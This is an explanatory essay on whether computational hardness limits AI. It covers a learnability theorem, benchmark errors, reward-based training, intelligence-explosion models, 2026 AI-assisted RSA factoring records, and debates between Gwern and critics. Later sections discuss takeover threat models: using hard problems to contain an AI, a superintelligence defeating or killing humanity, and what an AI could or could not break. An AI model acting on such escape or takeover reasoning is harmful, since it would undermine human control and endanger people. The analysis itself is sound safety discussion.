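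None of this shows that the systems are human-like. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, including one no mathematician would have thought of, and a system can learn from the checker's results instead of records of what people do. Learning from a proof checker is a different problem from AI-by-Learning.

The results bear on van Rooij's broader claim, in Radboud University's press release, that AI systems "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition. If the claim is about what AI systems can do, it is now very hard to defend in mathematics. A defender could answer that mathematics is a specialised domain like chess, which the 2024 paper never treated as out of reach. But research mathematics, unlike chess, regularly requires new concepts, and the paper lists reasoning and problem-solving among the capacities too general to model. If the claim is instead that machines do not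 reason as people do, the theorem, which is about behaviour, does not establish it.

### Mistakes on easy questions

The same systems make mistakes that few people would make. Kelly and colleagues built a test of 544 easy questions, in groups of four closely related questions. One question shows a picture of several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The team tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When models had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all four questions in a group, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

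Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so these error rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general. The best five models succeeded at least once on every group of questions. Training had therefore produced systems that could do these tasks, but not reliably.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) found a larger gap in vision. It contains 2,876 questions about images, screened to make sure people can answer them. The best of eight models solved 65.6% within three tries. On written questions, the gap has almost disappeared. Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of over 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, and Claude Fable reached 81.9%. The statement on the benchmark's website that people outperform every model has since been crossed out.

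Such mistakes do not prove that there is a barrier no amount of training could remove, as an older example shows. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29. Counting is computationally trivial. The likely explanation for the gap is that 30 is more common in written text than 29, and GPT-4 had learned to favour common text. GPT-4 also decoded simple ciphers correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely series of words.

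Errors caused by intractability should instead become more frequent as problems get larger, and persist when developers change the training data or the design of the model. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months, so intractability did not cause the earlier failures. Errors in visual perception have lasted longer, but children learn to see, and neural networks have learned many visual tasks from labelled photographs. Nothing in the results of Kelly and colleagues suggests that the remaining errors grow exponentially with the size of the picture.

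### Which versions of the claim survive

The evidence is strongly against the claim that existing systems fail even the theorem's low standard, at least for written language. GPT-3 already far exceeded that standard in 2020. Defenders who still want to make the claim about human behaviour as a whole can best argue that text and laboratory choices are an easy part of it. They would then have to accept that machines can learn a large and varied part of human behaviour in a feasible amount of time, which conflicts with the 2024 paper's argument that language alone is as hard to learn as all of cognition.

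The evidence fits well with a more modest position, that current systems differ from people in ways experiments can reveal and that predicting behaviour does not explain it. Psychologists who replace human participants with language models therefore risk studying the wrong thing. Van Rooij and Guest repeated this warning in 2026. It is based on experiments like those on reading times and does not need a proof of intractability.

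Some human behaviour may also still be infeasible to learn from records of what people do. Centaur's data come from experimental sessions that each fit into about 32,768 tokens, and most of the choices are among a few options. The data contain no record of how someone raises a child, keeps a friendship going for decades or decides to change careers. A test of such behaviour would have to include much longer histories and measure whether the data and computation needed for a given accuracy rise steeply as the histories get longer.

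## Whether the results bear on dangerous AI

Some people infer from the intractability argument that fears of powerful AI are misplaced, because if no feasible method can produce a machine with human abilities, no machine will be able to outwit or overpower humanity. This inference assumes that only a human-like machine can be dangerous. The Ingenia Theorem does not support that assumption, because it is about matching human behaviour.

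Suppose a program searches banking software for security flaws and finds one that no person would have noticed. This would count as a failure under the theorem's definition, but thieves could still use the program to empty accounts.

Some dangers depend on imitation, such as fraud by a machine that poses as someone's relative and asks for money. But the machine only has to be convincing for a few minutes, and in Jones and Bergen's experiment judges usually took GPT-4.5 for the human after a conversation of that length. Poor imitations can be dangerous too. If van Rooij and colleagues are right that existing systems are decoys, a hospital that trusts one to make a doctor's decisions will run into errors it did not expect.

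### Learning from checkable rewards

Developers now train language models on more than records of what people do. After training a model on text, they give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematical questions or programming tasks graded by tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training adjusts its weights to make the successful attempts more likely, so the model can learn from solutions that no person has written.

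The first stage of training still uses human text, but the resulting model only has to succeed occasionally, not match human behaviour closely. If one attempt in 1,000 is right, 5,000 attempts have a more than 99% chance of including at least one success. The method fails when success is too rare. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete a ten-step solution about once in 1,000 attempts, but a 100-step solution only about once in 10³⁰. In such cases, developers need to start with easier problems or reward partial progress.

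Several hardness results still apply to learning from rewards. Any example with a yes/no label can become a task in which the learner sees the input, guesses the label and earns a reward if the guess is right. The reward reveals the label, so the learner gets the same information as from a labelled example. A reward-based method that could learn every small circuit would therefore also learn pseudorandom functions, which is impossible if they are secure. Training also remains NP-hard. Earning the full reward on the 407 examples from Blum and Rivest's construction means fitting all 407, so finding the best weights for their three-unit network is as hard as it is with labelled examples.

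Other results depend on conditions that this kind of training can avoid. The Ingenia Theorem is about learning from samples of behaviour, and its proof needs a limit on the program's length. A hidden parity without noise is hard to learn using only averages over random examples, but easy for a learner that chooses its own inputs. An AI agent that writes software can often choose its inputs, because it can run a program on any input and see the result.

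### The rising cost of better minds

Another argument accepts that human-level AI is possible but disputes that it would lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each AI designs a better one at an ever faster pace. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam says he thinks this idea is almost certainly wrong because the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. In computational chemistry, for example, even the fastest and crudest approximations take time proportional to the square of the number of particles.

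Suppose that designing a mind is also a problem of this kind, so that a mind twice as intelligent takes four times as much work. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can do twice the team's work, so its successor will be √2 times as intelligent as itself, an improvement of about 41%. That successor has an advantage of only √2 over its own designer, so the next improvement is 19%, and the one after that is 9%. If the work grows as the p-th power of intelligence, the improvements multiply to

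2^(1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³ + …) = 2^(1/(p−1))

For p = 2 the total is 2, so the process stops when the AI has doubled its original intelligence.

The result is very sensitive to p. For p = 1.1 the total is 2¹⁰, or about a thousandfold. The model also gives every generation the same computing power and time. With p = 2, doubling the computing power for each generation would make every successor twice as intelligent as the last. Nobody knows the right value of p, or even what unit to measure intelligence in. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, compared the question to the Drake equation for extraterrestrial life, a chain of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

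Even if Naam's figures are right, they are not very reassuring. His first AI is already twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it, so the process ends at four times the team's level. Naam believes that people can build digital minds but disputes how fast the change would be. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, likewise argues that the hypothesis of rapid self-improvement rests on implausible assumptions about growth. But AI could be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that self-improvement, which it defines to include cases where the gains soon fizzle out, might be extremely dangerous because it would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research.

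A 2025 essay on the blog of Pebblebed, an investor, *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, draws a more sweeping conclusion. Its author argues that the strongest worries about AI don't justify extreme measures because they are too hard to falsify, and complains that they tend to presuppose a superintelligence with godlike powers of computation. Computer scientists can prove theorems about hard problems, though not about "intelligence", and those theorems constrain every possible program. The author thinks natural problems are often hard enough to contain an AI, and that engineers could build further barriers out of hard problems, as cryptographers do.

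Theorems that limit every possible program are a fair objection to anyone who assumes that a superintelligence could compute anything. But they limit people too, so they don't show that a machine will have no advantage over people. The author acknowledges having no exact way to turn results in cryptography into results about AI safety.

### Better than people, but not perfect

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern lists the unstated steps in such arguments. The arguments require most important tasks to be intractable, so that even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. They also require the rewards for solving those slightly larger problems to be small, and to remain small even as they accumulate. Gwern thinks every step is doubtful or false.

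Hardness proofs usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, but an agent rarely needs an exact solution or faces the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a list of cities, is NP-hard. Yet Gwern reports that researchers have found the shortest tour for as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 had found a tour of 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. An agent or its owner can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot with poor vision can manage if its owner paints lines on the floor.

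In the discussion of *computation complexity of agi design*, one reader pointed out that for many problems, if P and NP differ, no fast algorithm can guarantee an approximate answer beyond a certain quality. For example, in a formula with three different variables in each clause, setting the variables at random satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fixed share is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies every clause. But this result is also about the worst case, and SAT solvers often do far better on industrial formulas.

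Gwern also points out that complexity theory ignores constant factors, such as hardware speed and code quality. How much these help depends on how the work grows with the input size, n. A computer 1,000 times faster can handle an input about 32 times as large if the work grows as n², but only about ten units larger if it grows as 2ⁿ. So for exponential problems, the step that Gwern attacks is roughly correct, and the best agent gets only slightly further than the rest.

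The argument then depends on whether a slight lead matters, and in a contest it can matter a great deal. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, whose peak chess rating was about 2882, with a 2016 chess program rated 3358. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches, even though neither player comes close to perfect chess. Similarly, a human has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, and although the extra neurons surely brought diminishing returns, humans have still taken over the planet.

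Chess suits Gwern's case unusually well because it has fixed rules and only two players. A slight advantage may matter less against many opponents who can cooperate, or in situations governed mostly by luck. The essay shows that the complexity argument fails to establish that AI will be harmless, but showing that AI would win such contests requires other evidence.

A complexity theorist who writes online as lazygraduatestudent criticised the essay in 2016. The critic thinks Gwern is too quick to explain away hard problems, many of which are hard in practice as well as in theory. Working out who would win from a random position in the board game Go might be beyond a quantum computer the size of the galaxy. Predicting how the world will react to a political manoeuvre might also be impossible, so it is a mistake to think a superintelligent AI would be omnipotent. The critic still agrees that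 such an AI could kill everyone. It could beat people at Go every time without playing perfectly, because people can't solve the problems that are too hard for it either.

Gwern replied that an agent may be able to control what it can't predict, an idea he takes from John von Neumann's hopes of controlling the weather. The critic answered that some problems, such as Go, are hard without being unstable, and so offer nothing to control. They also disagreed about how much hard problems could protect people, and the critic's main example was RSA encryption.

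Someone who thinks that designing a general AI is intractable can still expect dangerous AI. The post *computation complexity of agi design* takes this position, suggesting that governments could copy or modify the human brain instead of starting from nothing. It warns that an authoritarian government might do this first and use loyal superhuman minds to set up a worldwide dictatorship.

### The RSA records of 2026

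In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of numbers like those in RSA public keys and challenged people to factor them. By 2020, the largest one anyone had factored had 829 bits. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, announced the factors of an 862-bit number. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis (2026) published the factors of an 896-bit number in *RSA-896*. He had factored it with Claude.

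AI coding agents helped with both records, but they did not find a new way to factor. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, and the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (one GPU-year is a single graphics processor running for a year). The software uses the number field sieve, the best published method for numbers of this size. For a number N, its running time is roughly proportional to

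exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, an 896-bit number takes about 6.7 times as much work as an 829-bit one. Better engineering made up the difference without changing the formula. Ordinary RSA keys have 2,048 bits, and *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks the records, calculates that factoring one is about 35 billion times as hard as factoring the 896-bit number. That comes to about a trillion GPU-years. Even with software a million times faster, it would take a million GPU-years.

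The formula describes only the best published method. Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that the undisclosed weaknesses the companies had reported to the US government lie in the mathematics behind some widely used cryptography, though not in the new standards designed to resist quantum computers. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who was briefed on the discovery and advises people to assume that it affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, another common basis for encryption. So the unpublished work may have undermined the hardness of factoring, even though the September records did not. This is also a problem for the Pebblebed author's proposal, because it relies on a barrier made of problems that are believed to be hard but may not be.

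A problem can also lose its theoretical hardness without becoming easier to solve in practice. The quantum attack on lattices that Anthropic released in November runs in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n), which is far below exponential for large n. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that the structured lattice problems the attack solves no longer count as hard for quantum computers. But CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, finds that the attack is far slower than older ones when used against the current standards.

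### What no system can do

A hard task protects people only if attackers can't get around it. In a 2016 exchange with Gwern, lazygraduatestudent imagined two people with devices that could only edit and encrypt text. In that case, even a superintelligence would have to break the cipher or get hold of a device to read their messages. Gwern replied that real attackers do go after the devices, and that people make mistakes when building them.

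Some tasks will still be out of reach for every system, and a few of these limits do not depend on unproved assumptions. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess, extended to boards of any size, takes exponential time. A superintelligent machine could beat every human at this game, but on a large enough board it could not always find the best move. It also could not read a message encrypted with a properly used one-time pad. A 100-letter ciphertext fits every possible 100-letter message equally well, so neither greater intelligence nor more computing power would help identify the right one.
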